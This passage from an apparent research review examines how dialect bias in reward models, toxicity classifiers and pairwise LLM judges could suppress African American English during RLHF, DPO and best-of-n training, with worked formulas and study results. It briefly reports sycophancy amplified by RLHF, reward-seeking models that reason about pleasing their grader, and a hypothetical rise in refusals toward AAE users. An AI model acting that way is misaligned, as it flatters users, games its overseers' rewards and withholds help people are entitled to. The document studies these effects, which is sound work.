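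The Allen Institute for AI built two of the models from different versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The one built on the pretrained version scored SAE problems 0.41 points higher than AAE problems, while the one built on the version trained to follow instructions scored AAE problems 0.19 points higher. A developer therefore can't assume that reward models from the same source will have the same dialect bias.

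Yang also scored individual tokens that appeared only in the AAE texts or only in the SAE texts, presenting each as a reply to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens found only in AAE scored 0.50 points higher on average than those found only in SAE, with a *d* of 0.24. Nine of the ten models gave the AAE tokens higher scores, and the tenth showed almost no difference.

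This is surprising because toxicity classifiers penalize AAE words in particular. But the tokens are not matched in meaning. Yang's examples of AAE tokens include "wanna" and "lil", while the SAE tokens include "Calculate" and "regardless". None of these is a sensible answer to the question, and a formal word from a programming exercise may be an especially poor one. An average over so many tokens could also hide heavy penalties for a few, such as reclaimed slurs. The test makes a general penalty on AAE vocabulary unlikely in these models, but it is weak evidence of how they would score a whole reply in AAE.

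### Why the two studies disagree

Yang changed the dialect of the prompt and kept the reply the same, whereas Mire and colleagues also varied the reply. Suppose a reward model takes 0.4 points off every reply to an AAE prompt. If a good reply scores 2.0 and a poor one 1.0 with the SAE prompt, they score 1.6 and 0.6 with the AAE prompt. Yang's test would show a gap of 0.4, but the good reply would still score 1.0 more than the poor one, so training would push the policy in the same direction as with the SAE prompt. Conversely, a reward model could treat both prompts alike and still give AAE replies much lower scores, and Yang's test would show no gap.

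So Yang's results do not contradict the finding about replies, nor do they measure the reward gap between two replies that the policy might produce. A gap between prompts would matter if a developer compared scores across conversations. For example, Fein and colleagues list data filtering as a use of reward models, and a filter that kept only high-scoring conversations could remove AAE users' conversations more often.

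The source of the AAE text probably also matters. People rewrote Yang's problems in AAE, while software translated most of Mire and colleagues' material. Both studies found mostly small gaps, in both directions, when people wrote the AAE. The large, consistent gaps appear only with the software translations. Neither study tested reward models on ordinary chatbot prompts with AAE replies written by AAE speakers, which would be the most useful material. Mire and colleagues recommend collecting such a dataset.

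The kind of task may also matter. Yang used reasoning problems and always supplied the right answer, which presumably leaves less room for style to affect the score than in open-ended chat. Yang's models are also newer, and their developers may have trained them on better data. That alone is unlikely to have removed their sensitivity to wording, because three of Yang's ten models are among the five in which Fein and colleagues found biases about style.

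Unfamiliarity could account for part of the penalty in the translated set. A reward model starts out as a language model, and Yang found that pretrained language models predict AAE less well than SAE. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of language models as judges, cites evidence that such judges favor text they can predict easily. Strange respellings would then lower a score even if the model had learned nothing negative about AAE. If this were the whole explanation, AAE tweets should also have scored consistently lower, but they did not.

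### Judges that compare two texts side by side

Some developers replace human labelers, or the reward model itself, with a language model prompted to choose the better of two replies. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this could increase dialect bias. The study used 2,019 tweet pairs of the same kind, each an AAE tweet with an SAE version written by a person. Three language models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as politeness, aggression and intelligence. In one condition the model rated each tweet alone, and in the other it rated both versions together.

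Even alone, the AAE tweets got worse ratings on nearly every trait. The differences were negligible for determination and moderate for articulation, where *d* was between about 0.59 and 0.69. When the tweets appeared together, most gaps grew. For DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, *d* rose by 52% on average. These are some of the average ratings from the side-by-side condition:

| Trait | Llama 3.1 8B, SAE → AAE | Small OpenAI model, SAE → AAE | DeepSeek-V3, SAE → AAE |
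|---|---|---|---|
| Rudeness | 2.37 → 3.15 | 1.87 → 2.24 | 2.06 → 2.64 |
| Aggression | 2.39 → 2.73 | 1.20 → 2.28 | 1.96 → 2.47 |
| Articulation | 3.84 → 3.03 | 3.51 → 2.87 | 3.31 → 1.83 |
| Incoherence | 1.93 → 3.14 | 2.80 → 2.22 | 1.84 → 3.24 |

All three models rated the AAE tweets higher than the SAE versions on rudeness and aggression, which are close to what a toxicity judge measures. The OpenAI model was an exception on incoherence, where it rated the SAE versions worse.

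The increase is less certain than the bias itself. Other versions of Llama had smaller side-by-side gaps than Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers say comparison did not consistently amplify their bias. Both prompts asked about the tweets' content, but the side-by-side prompt requested ratings under the headings "Person 1" and "Person 2", which may have encouraged the models to judge the speakers. Rating a tweet as unsophisticated is also not the same as judging that it would be a worse reply.

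Research on other biases makes the result more plausible. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested judges on pairs in which the worse reply looks attractive but doesn't follow the instructions. GPT-4o-mini's choices matched people's on 78% of these pairs when it scored the replies separately, and on 68% when it compared them directly. On ordinary pairs, direct comparison did better, matching people's choices 67% of the time, against 62% for separate scoring. A developer who gave up pairwise judging to limit superficial biases could therefore lose accuracy on ordinary pairs.

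Pairwise choices can also exaggerate a bias even when the judge's reactions to the texts stay the same. If a judge would give an SAE reply 4.0 and an equally good AAE reply 3.9, the label records only that the SAE reply won. If every such pair has the same small difference, SAE wins every time. A reward model trained on those labels would learn a large gap from a tiny one, and DPO would train the chatbot directly on the same one-sided choices.

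Most reward models score one reply at a time, so the side-by-side effect does not arise during scoring. But their training labels usually come from comparisons, and could reflect the effect if a language model made them. An audit that shows a judge one text at a time may also miss the effect, and so underestimate the bias of a judge that makes pairwise choices.

### Which claim is safe?

The evidence supports a fairly narrow claim, that many open reward models give chatbot replies lower scores when software has translated them into AAE, even when the user's prompt was translated the same way. Training with one of these models would probably discourage the grammar and spellings that the software produces. Developers have reason enough to test their own reward models, especially since Yang points out that closed commercial systems may behave differently from the open ones studied.

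Reward models may not generally penalize AAE as its speakers write it. On human-written text, more of the models Mire and colleagues tested favored AAE than favored SAE. The evidence of bias in toxicity classifiers is stronger because it includes high error rates on real tweets. Adding a toxicity classifier to a broader reward could therefore introduce a dialect penalty that the reward model did not have.

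## How could a biased reward change the way a model writes?

Training against a classifier that penalizes AAE could remove almost all of the dialect from a model's replies or hardly any, depending largely on the size of that penalty relative to the KL penalty, which keeps the model near its earlier behavior. A short formula combines the two penalties to predict how often the trained model would use AAE on its training prompts. The formula doesn't cover other prompts, where any effect depends on how the model generalizes.

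### The odds formula

For a single prompt, let π_ref(y) be the probability of a reply y under the reference model, π(y) its probability under the trained policy, and r(y) the judge's score. Training tries to maximize the average score minus β times the KL divergence. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one reply to another cannot improve the total, so this quantity must be the same for every reply:

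r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Rearranging it gives the best possible policy:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now compare an AAE reply with an SAE reply that means the same. Dividing one probability by the other cancels Z and leaves only the reward gap δ, the SAE score minus the AAE score:

new odds of AAE = old odds of AAE × exp(−δ/β)

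The odds are the probability of the AAE version divided by the probability of the SAE version. Suppose a model writes 10% of its replies in AAE, its AAE and SAE replies have the same range of content, and the gap is always 0.3. The odds start at 0.10/0.90, or 0.111. At a β of 0.1, the formula multiplies them by exp(−3), or about 0.05, and the share of AAE replies falls to about 0.55%. At a β of 1, it multiplies them by about 0.74, and the share falls only to about 7.6%.

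| Reward gap δ | AAE share at β = 1 | At β = 0.3 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.6% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| 0.20 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.30 | 7.6% | 3.9% | 0.55% |
| 0.73 | 5.1% | 1.0% | 0.008% |

The gap of 0.20 is Perspective's and the gap of 0.73 is Detoxify's, both for "Cant fuhgit you". The two rows are not estimates of what either classifier would do in practice.

The KL penalty does little to preserve behavior that is already rare. Cutting AAE from 10% of replies to 0.55% adds only about 0.08 to the KL divergence, and eliminating it would add 0.11. If the model had used AAE in only 1% of its replies, eliminating it would add just 0.01. A developer who watched only the total divergence would probably miss the change.

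The formula describes the end point of training, which a real run may not reach. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) notes that practical algorithms approximate it when they run near convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. DPO is derived from the same formula, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference training, explains, so a preference for SAE in DPO's training pairs should have a similar effect.

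### What counts as the reward gap

The effect sizes for reward models in the previous section can't be used as δ in the formula, because Cohen's *d* is relative to the spread of the scores. A *d* of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of 0.12 if a judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and to a gap of 1.8 if the standard deviation is 3. At a β of 1, the first gap would reduce AAE from 10% of replies to 9.0%, and the second would reduce it to 1.8%. Yang's differences in points can't be used as δ either, because they compare prompts.

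The average gap can also mislead, because the effect depends on how the penalty is spread across replies. If the judge takes 0.6 points off half of the AAE replies, perhaps those with certain words, and nothing off the other half, the average gap is still 0.3. But at a β of 0.1, the AAE share falls from 10% to 5.3%, instead of the 0.55% that a uniform 0.3-point penalty would produce. The model nearly stops writing the penalized half and keeps the rest. Since the evidence on toxicity classifiers mostly concerns words and spellings, training against one might remove AAE vocabulary while leaving much of the grammar.

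Once a model has stopped producing abuse, GRPO could make a tiny dialect penalty affect training as much as a large one. This is because it usually divides each reply's difference from the group average by the spread of scores within the group. If a group has eight harmless replies to one prompt, seven in SAE with identical scores and one in AAE with a lower score, the AAE reply gets roughly −2.5 after the division, whether the original gap was 0.01 or 0.5. Some newer versions of GRPO leave out the division.

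### Preference collapse

A dialect can almost disappear even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a question on which 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% prefer another. Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximizes reward always gives the majority's reply. They call this loss of minority preferences "preference collapse" and prove that a KL penalty does not always prevent it.

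If 51% of people prefer a reply in SAE and 49% prefer one in AAE, the logistic model that developers use to train reward models gives the SAE reply a reward only 0.04 higher. A model that starts out using each reply half the time would then give the SAE one 51% of the time if β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 1, 60% of the time if it is 0.1, and 98% of the time if it is 0.01. At a β of 1, a model that already gave the SAE reply 90% of the time would still do so about 90% of the time, even though people are almost evenly divided, because the KL penalty keeps it close to the reference model.

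Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the language model's replies match the proportions the reward model implies. In their experiments, this reduced a measure of the mismatch by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for the smaller OPT-1.3B. This method would not correct for a biased reward model, because the language model would still learn to match the reward model's preferences.

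### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also use a judge without training the model. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n replies to a prompt and the user sees only the one with the highest score. If AAE replies always score below SAE replies, the user sees an AAE reply only when all n replies are in AAE. For a model that writes AAE 10% of the time, this happens once in 10,000 prompts when n is 4. For a model that writes AAE half the time, the rate is 6.25% when n is 4 and 0.0015% when n is 16.

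The size of the gap makes no difference in this extreme case, since a reply that scores 0.001 points lower is rejected just like one that scores 0.3 points lower. In practice the scores overlap, because some AAE replies are better than the SAE replies they are compared with. With two samples and a 10% AAE rate, 18% of pairs contain one reply of each kind. If the AAE reply is chosen in 40% of those pairs, users see AAE 8.2% of the time, compared with 1% if it is never chosen.

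Shapira and colleagues derive an exact expression for the general case, which shows that the result depends more on the highest-scoring replies as n grows. So a judge that scored AAE only slightly lower on average could still exclude it almost completely if the highest scores always went to SAE.

### Dialect and reward have to be correlated

The reward gap compares two versions of the same reply, but the replies that a model samples also differ in content. Shapira and colleagues studied this problem for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They prove that under weak reward pressure, a trait becomes more common if, among the model's own samples, replies with the trait score higher on average than replies without it, and less common if they score lower. In their experiments, gaps in reward were common and predicted whether sycophancy increased or decreased. Their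 β is the inverse of the β used here, so a small β in their paper means weak pressure.

In the invented example from the first section, the judge gave two harmless SAE replies 0.97 and 0.90, a harmless AAE reply 0.80, and an SAE insult 0.25. The three SAE replies average 0.71, so AAE is positively correlated with reward despite the judge's bias. If each reply starts with a probability of 25%, the formula raises the AAE reply's probability slightly, to 25.9%, at a β of 1. At a β of 0.1, it lowers that probability to 10.9%, because the stronger pressure favors the two highest-scoring replies, which are both in SAE. A judge could therefore seem harmless to the dialect in a short or weak training run but suppress it in a stronger one.

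The correlation must also exist among replies to the same prompt. If a model always answered one group of prompts in AAE and the rest in SAE, training would never compare AAE and SAE replies to the same prompt. Under weak pressure, the drop in the AAE rate p is approximately (δ/β) × p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is 50% and close to zero when p is near 0% or 100%. The AAE rate therefore falls most in a model that sometimes uses AAE with a given user.

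Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the same process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Biologists use it to calculate how the average of a trait changes between generations. For a fixed trait of a model's replies, the equation is:

change in the trait's average = Cov(ω, s)

Here s measures how much of the trait a reply has, ω is the reply's probability after a training step divided by its probability before, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when s and ω tend to rise together. In a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible replies to each, the reward never depended on the trait. The trait still became more common when the researchers correlated it positively with the quality that earned reward, and less common when they correlated it negatively. When no possible reply had the trait, its frequency did not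 change.

Soubki and colleagues also trained a half-billion-parameter model on arithmetic questions that came with a hint, and rewarded only correct answers. They measured how much wrong hints swayed the model, and the equation closely tracked the change during training. The equation follows from the definition of an average, so it holds whatever caused the change. The match shows only that researchers can estimate from samples how much a trait changes. To show that a biased judge caused a loss of AAE, they would also have to establish that the judge's scores were responsible for ω.

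### The judge scores only what the model writes

This kind of reinforcement learning is on-policy, so the model trains on its own current replies. If 1% of a model's replies contain AAE, only about 8% of groups of eight replies include one that does. At a rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups do. The other groups contain no AAE to score against SAE, so the judge cannot penalize the dialect directly. The loss of AAE that the odds formula predicts may therefore take far longer than any real training run.

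This limit does not apply to DPO in the same way, because DPO usually learns from a fixed set of reply pairs, which may contain AAE that the model would never have written itself. DPO's effect on AAE then depends on how often AAE appears in those pairs, and the public preference datasets that Mire and colleagues examined seem to contain very little of it.

Reinforcement learning can also make a rare behavior rarer when the model hardly ever tries it. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on text puzzles about locked chests. A key opened most chests, but a few needed a hammer, and after the key had failed twice, the hammer was the better choice. When the hammer appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions at that point in the pretraining games, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs learned to switch to it.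 Because the key kept earning rewards, training also reduced the models' small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

AAE could decline in the same way. As SAE replies earn rewards, they become more probable, and AAE replies could become less probable because the probabilities of all replies must add up to 1. But the puzzle models were trained without a KL penalty, which would limit such a decline, and they had about 11 million parameters, very few by current standards. The result shows that the decline is possible, but not how large it would be in a chatbot.

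Training a model to use a dialect again could be harder than training it to stop. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that a run had an even chance of learning a rare action when about 35 groups of attempts were expected to include a success. If the same threshold applied to a chatbot whose developer began rewarding good AAE replies, a model that used AAE 1% of the time would need about 450 groups of eight replies. If earlier training had reduced its use to 0.05%, it would need nearly 9,000. The threshold varied with the training method, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly the amount of training needed grows as AAE becomes rarer.

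### How the effect could spread to other prompts

The odds formula treats every prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on some of them changes its replies to others. These shared parameters are the only way a toxicity score could change the dialect of a bedtime story or a recipe if the training included no requests for them.

A biased reward would most likely reduce a model's use of African American English (AAE) by discouraging informal language in general. Insults, slang, swearing and AAE often occur together in the text that models learn from. Suppose a model writes informally in 30% of its replies and uses AAE in 1%, always as part of an informal reply. About 94% of groups of eight replies would contain an informal one, but only 8% would contain AAE. If informal replies tended to score lower, training would steadily push the model to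 write formally. If informal replies fell from 30% to 5%, and AAE fell in proportion, AAE would drop to about 0.17% even if the classifier had scored almost none of it. Other informal varieties of English would decline as well.

The puzzle experiment supports the idea that models learn general habits. Of 210 runs in which switching to the hammer was rare, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine test rules and 53 learned to switch for all of them. In one run, the model never tried the switch on one rule during training, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The models had learned to try the other tool after a failure, whichever tool it was. However, the nine rules had the same structure, while a recipe and an argument about politics have much less in common.

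Broader training might make general habits more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training setups. It predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many kinds of task. The researchers' main concern is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to please whatever is grading it.

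An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, explains the idea with a toy model in which an AI can learn a separate skill for each kind of task or one strategy that helps with all of them. Every new kind of task gives the AI more practice with the general strategy, so with enough variety that strategy becomes dominant, provided it has some initial advantage and carries over between tasks at least as well as the separate skills. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic.

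Writing in formal SAE could be such a general strategy. It would improve a biased toxicity score on stories, advice and small talk alike, whereas learning which remarks are insulting takes finer judgment in each setting. If so, dialect bias would spread more when a developer applied the toxicity score to a wide range of prompts than when they applied it only to prompts that provoke abuse. No one appears to have tested this prediction with a dialect.

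A small KL divergence would not rule out the spread of dialect bias. In one set of runs in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with an assigned persona scored sequences of numbers written by a Qwen model. The reward rose in all 96 runs and a hidden trait passed from the judge to the model, while the final KL divergence was only 0.089. If scores on numbers can transmit an unrelated trait with so little divergence, scores that openly favor one style of writing could plausibly affect writing on other topics too.

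A model's language can also change when the reward doesn't depend on it. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proves that reinforcement learning on checkable answers doesn't limit how far a model's language can drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning does. Koller observed models drifting into odd or seemingly nonsensical wording in their written reasoning on unfamiliar problems. A decrease in African American English after reinforcement learning would therefore not be enough to show that the classifier was biased.

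### Predictions for the four outcomes

**Default use** of AAE should fall, but only slightly if it is already low. With δ three times as large as β, as in the first worked example, a model that used AAE in 1% of replies to neutral prompts would end up using it in 0.05%. The sampling limit makes this drop slow unless the model moves away from informal language in general. A study would need thousands of replies to detect a change of that size.

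**Mirroring** is more vulnerable. If a model answers AAE users in AAE half the time, the same penalty would reduce that to about 5%. Nearly every group of replies to those users would contain both varieties, so the difference in reward would affect the model early in training. This assumes that some training prompts are in AAE. A judge that is also given the prompt could protect mirroring, but the reward models Mire and colleagues tested would have done little to protect it.

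**Competence** in writing AAE could survive a penalty that is the same for every AAE reply. When a user asks for AAE and every sampled reply is in AAE, that penalty cancels and doesn't change which replies the model favors. A penalty that grows with the number of dialect features would not cancel, and would favor replies with only a few of those features over fluent AAE. The model might then still write recognizable AAE, but less well. The formula doesn't cover how well the model understands AAE.

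Training could make the model refuse AAE users more often if helpful replies to them tend to repeat their wording and lose points for it, while refusals do not. Suppose a helpful reply scores 0.20 below a refusal when the user writes in AAE and 0.05 below when the user writes in SAE. At a β of 0.1, training would raise the refusal rate from 2% for both groups to 13% for AAE users and 3% for SAE users. These numbers are invented, but a developer could measure the real score gaps by scoring refusals and helpful replies to matched prompts before training.

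## What happened when models were trained or steered with such scores?

In two studies from 2021, reducing a language model's toxicity made it worse at predicting text, more so for AAE than for SAE or white-aligned English. Neither study used reinforcement learning. Researchers who did use reinforcement learning against a toxicity classifier did not measure dialect. A 2025 experiment combined reinforcement learning with a dialect test, but the test measured the model's attitudes toward AAE speakers, not its writing.

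Most of these models are tiny by current standards, so their results are weak evidence of how today's chatbots write. They are still useful as history and as evidence about mechanisms.

### Four ways of detoxifying GPT-2

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium (about 350 million parameters). All four methods relied on Civil Comments, Jigsaw's public dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity.

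- Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) trains the model further on comments labeled nontoxic.
- Plug and play language models (PPLM) use a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activations while it writes.
- GeDi combines the model's next-token probabilities with those of a second, smaller model, so that tokens typical of toxic text become less likely.
- Filtering is best-of-n sampling, with a classifier picking the least toxic of ten continuations.

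Only DAPT changes the model permanently, and it does so by imitation, like SFT. The other three methods stop affecting GPT-2 once the developer disconnects the classifier or the second model, so they can't show whether a penalty learned on some prompts would carry over to others.

Xu and colleagues used the same 2,019 tweet pairs as Kondapally and colleagues. They used Perspective to remove the toxic pairs, then measured the detoxified models' perplexity on the rest. Perplexity rose on both versions of the tweets, but disproportionately on the AAE versions. The filtering may have hidden part of the problem, since Perspective could have removed the AAE tweets that toxicity classifiers misjudge.

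The gap also widened as detoxification became stronger. GeDi has a strength setting, ω, which works much like 1/β in the odds formula. It is the exponent on the second model's judgment, so doubling it squares the penalty on a token. With ω at zero, perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on SAE. At the strongest setting in the comparison, it was almost 400 times as high. This does not mean that the model wrote 400 times worse, because perplexity rises steeply when a token gets almost no probability, and a few words that GeDi penalized that heavily could produce much of the increase.

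Each model then continued the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 SAE tweets, and crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from the original GPT-2. They rated the detoxified models lower on topic, fluency and style when the prompt was in AAE. The largest drop was in staying on topic, where workers preferred GeDi half as often after AAE prompts as after SAE prompts. GeDi continued one AAE tweet with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

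The style ratings come closest to testing whether the model mirrors the prompt's dialect, because a continuation in SAE would depart from the style of an AAE prompt. But the workers were choosing the better of two texts, and nobody counted dialect features. Xu and colleagues also note that crowdworkers are often unfamiliar with AAE.

Xu and colleagues blame the toxicity labels, which associate AAE with abuse. That is plausible because classifiers often over-flag the dialect, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. The methods learned from website comments but were tested on tweets, and the researchers acknowledge that this mismatch probably explains part of the increase even on SAE. AAE tweets presumably resemble website comments even less, so further training on randomly chosen comments, regardless of toxicity, might also have widened the gap and would have been a useful comparison.

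### Filtering what a model learns from

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind used a larger model, with 1.4 billion parameters. They trained several versions from scratch on C4, a large collection of web pages, after removing documents that Perspective scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. They also tried PPLM and a filter on the finished text, but did not use reinforcement learning.

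The dialect test measured loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity, on tweets in AAE and in white-aligned English. Before any filtering, the loss was 5.53 on AAE and 4.77 on white-aligned English, so perplexity was already about twice as high on AAE. One likely reason is that AAE makes up only about 0.07% of C4's documents. Filtering increased the loss on both kinds of tweet, but more on AAE.

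This agrees with the GPT-2 result, but it has two other possible explanations. First, these tweets are not matched pairs, so the AAE set may contain more swearing. That could raise the loss on its own, because on C4 documents the strictest filter raised the loss by 34% for those Perspective rated likely to be toxic and by only 7% for those it rated least likely. Second, the filter discarded most of the training data, and a model trained on less text may get worse at rare varieties first. Training another model on a random 22% of the documents would help separate the effect of the toxicity scores from that of having less data.

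Welbl and colleagues also had the models continue tweets in each dialect, and compared Perspective's view of the results with that of human raters.

| Measure of toxicity | Model | After AAE tweets | After white-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective: chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic | Unfiltered | 72% | 59% |
| Same | Strictest filter | 22% | 14% |
| Human raters: average score from 0 to 1 | Unfiltered | 0.11 | 0.10 |
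| Same | Strictest filter | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective scored both models' continuations of AAE tweets as more toxic, whereas human raters found about the same amount of toxicity after either dialect. If Perspective's scores had been used as the reward in reinforcement learning, continuations of AAE tweets would probably have received lower rewards even where people saw no extra offense. The human evidence is thin, because raters saw 100 samples for each combination of model and dialect. The standard errors ran from 0.02 to 0.04, so a real difference of several points could have gone unnoticed. The two sets of results are also hard to compare directly, because one measure uses the worst of 25 continuations and the other uses an average.

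Welbl and colleagues found that after strong detoxification, people disagreed with most of Perspective's high scores. Among the most strictly filtered model's continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Once a model rarely writes real abuse, a large share of the classifier's remaining penalties may be mistakes. The invented scores in the first section showed the same pattern once the insults were gone. The finding concerns identity words, and whether the pattern also holds for dialect features remains untested.

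The method matters as well as the classifier. Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, steered GPT-2 Large on 175 prompts, each with a male and a female version. The original model had a perplexity gap of 5.50 between the versions. PPLM increased the gap to 10.46 and barely reduced toxicity. Their own method used the same toxicity classifier as PPLM but reduced both toxicity and the gap, which fell to 2.84.

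That method regenerates a text with a lighter adjustment if its perplexity is too high, which may have kept the gap small. The study covered gender, not dialect, and did not use reinforcement learning. Pretrained models predict AAE less well than SAE, so the same limit on perplexity might reject good AAE more often than good SAE.

### Reinforcement learning against a toxicity classifier

In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) tried to avoid the side effects that the two 2021 studies had found. They trained the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update.

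They scored text with a toxicity classifier designed to be less biased against social groups. It was trained on Jigsaw's comments to do six tasks at once. Besides detecting toxicity and its subtypes, it identified which genders, religions, races and sexual orientations a comment mentioned. Learning to recognize "Muslim" or "gay" as an identity is meant to make the classifier less likely to treat the word itself as abuse.

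The training reduced toxicity by its own measure. On toxic sentence openings, the chance that at least one of 20 continuations was toxic fell from 70% to 4%. On nontoxic openings, it fell from 23% to 0.5%. Faal and colleagues also used prompts from BOLD, a dataset of Wikipedia sentences about people of different genders, races and religions, and found that toxicity fell for every group.

These groups are the people the prompts mention. A Wikipedia sentence about an African American actor is normally in SAE, so the result doesn't measure how the model handles AAE. None of the classifier's six tasks involved dialect either, and the classifier could have learned to accept the word "Black" while still penalizing habitual "be". Perspective supplied the evaluation's toxicity scores, so if training had made the model avoid AAE, part of that loss would probably have registered as an improvement.

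The KL penalty would have done little to prevent such a loss. Faal and colleagues adjusted β during training to target a divergence of 18 from the original model, more than 150 times the divergence caused by eliminating AAE in the previous section's example.

Other experiments of this kind also did not measure effects on dialect. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* trained GPT-2 large with Perspective's scores as the reward. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) used a related method. It converted Perspective's scores into five written labels, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic", and trained the model to write text that fits a given label. Both papers measured toxicity, fluency and the variety of word sequences.

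A loss of AAE could even have improved their fluency results. Both studies measured fluency by using another model, GPT-2 XL, to compute the perplexity of the trained model's output, with lower perplexity counting as more fluent. Xu and colleagues instead measured the detoxified model's own perplexity on fixed AAE tweets, so forgetting the dialect raised the perplexity. With GPT-2 XL scoring the output, replacing AAE with SAE would tend to lower the perplexity, because GPT-2 predicts SAE better. In the fine-grained experiment, the method with the lowest toxicity also had the lowest perplexity. Dialect may have had nothing to do with that, but the measurements can't rule out that it did.

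### How matched-guise probing works

The experiment that combined reinforcement learning with a dialect test used matched-guise probing, a test from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The test adapts a sociolinguistic technique in which people hear the same message in two accents and judge the speakers. In the adapted version, a language model reads a text in AAE or SAE and predicts a word that describes the text's author.

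For example, the researchers put a tweet beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" into the sentence "A person who says ... tends to be". They recorded the probability that the model gave to words such as "lazy" or "intelligent" as the next word. Then they did the same with the SAE version, which begins "I am so happy". For one trait, the association score is the average of this quantity over all the pairs of tweets:

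log [P(trait after the AAE text) / P(trait after the SAE text)]

A positive score means the model associates the trait more with AAE than with SAE. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after the AAE text and 0.1% after the SAE text, that pair contributes log 2, or 0.69. The researchers average over several wordings of the prompt because small changes can alter the probabilities. In a second version of the test, the AAE and SAE tweets come from different authors and have different meanings. This version is more realistic but doesn't separate dialect from topic.

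Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-4. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These were also among the top five stereotypes of African Americans that college students chose in 1933.

When asked about African Americans directly, the same models gave much more favorable descriptions. In hypothetical murder trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases when the text was in AAE and 22.8% when it was in SAE.

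Unlike most research on toxicity classifiers, this study tested grammar separately from vocabulary. Each feature it examined, including habitual "be" and a dropped copula, evoked the stereotypes on its own. Misspelled text and other dialects, such as Appalachian English, did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against nonstandard writing can't fully explain the stereotypes.

Larger models were better at predicting AAE but had stronger negative associations with its speakers. A perplexity test alone would have missed this increase in bias.

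Hofmann and colleagues examined the effect of training on human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which was not trained this way, with GPT-3.5, which was. When the prompt named African Americans, the average favorability of the adjectives the models associated with them rose from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. For AAE speakers whose race the prompt did not mention, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be chance. The two models may also differ in ways unrelated to human feedback, so this was not a controlled test.

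### Reinforcement learning with a general reward model

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test by training three copies of the pretrained Llama 3 8B themselves, using Anthropic's public preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained one copy with DPO and another with ORPO, a similar method that needs no reference model. They trained the third with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares each sampled reply's reward with the average reward of the other replies to the same prompt.

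According to the main text, RLOO used OffsetBias-RM as the judge. This model suits a test of dialect bias because it is one of only six reward models that Mire and colleagues found to favor SAE in both software-translated and human-written text. But it is a general reward model, not a toxicity classifier.

The table gives the average association scores before and after training, combining the two versions of the test. Positive numbers mean a stronger association with AAE. The last column is the score for unfavorable traits minus the score for favorable ones.

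| Model | Unfavorable traits | Neutral traits | Favorable traits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, pretrained | 0.353 | −0.025 | 0.230 | 0.12 |
| After RLOO | 0.426 | 0.003 | 0.281 | 0.15 |
| After DPO | 0.551 | −0.031 | 0.238 | 0.31 |
| After ORPO | 0.606 | 0.070 | 0.371 | 0.24 |
| Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct | 0.152 | −0.146 | −0.029 | 0.18 |

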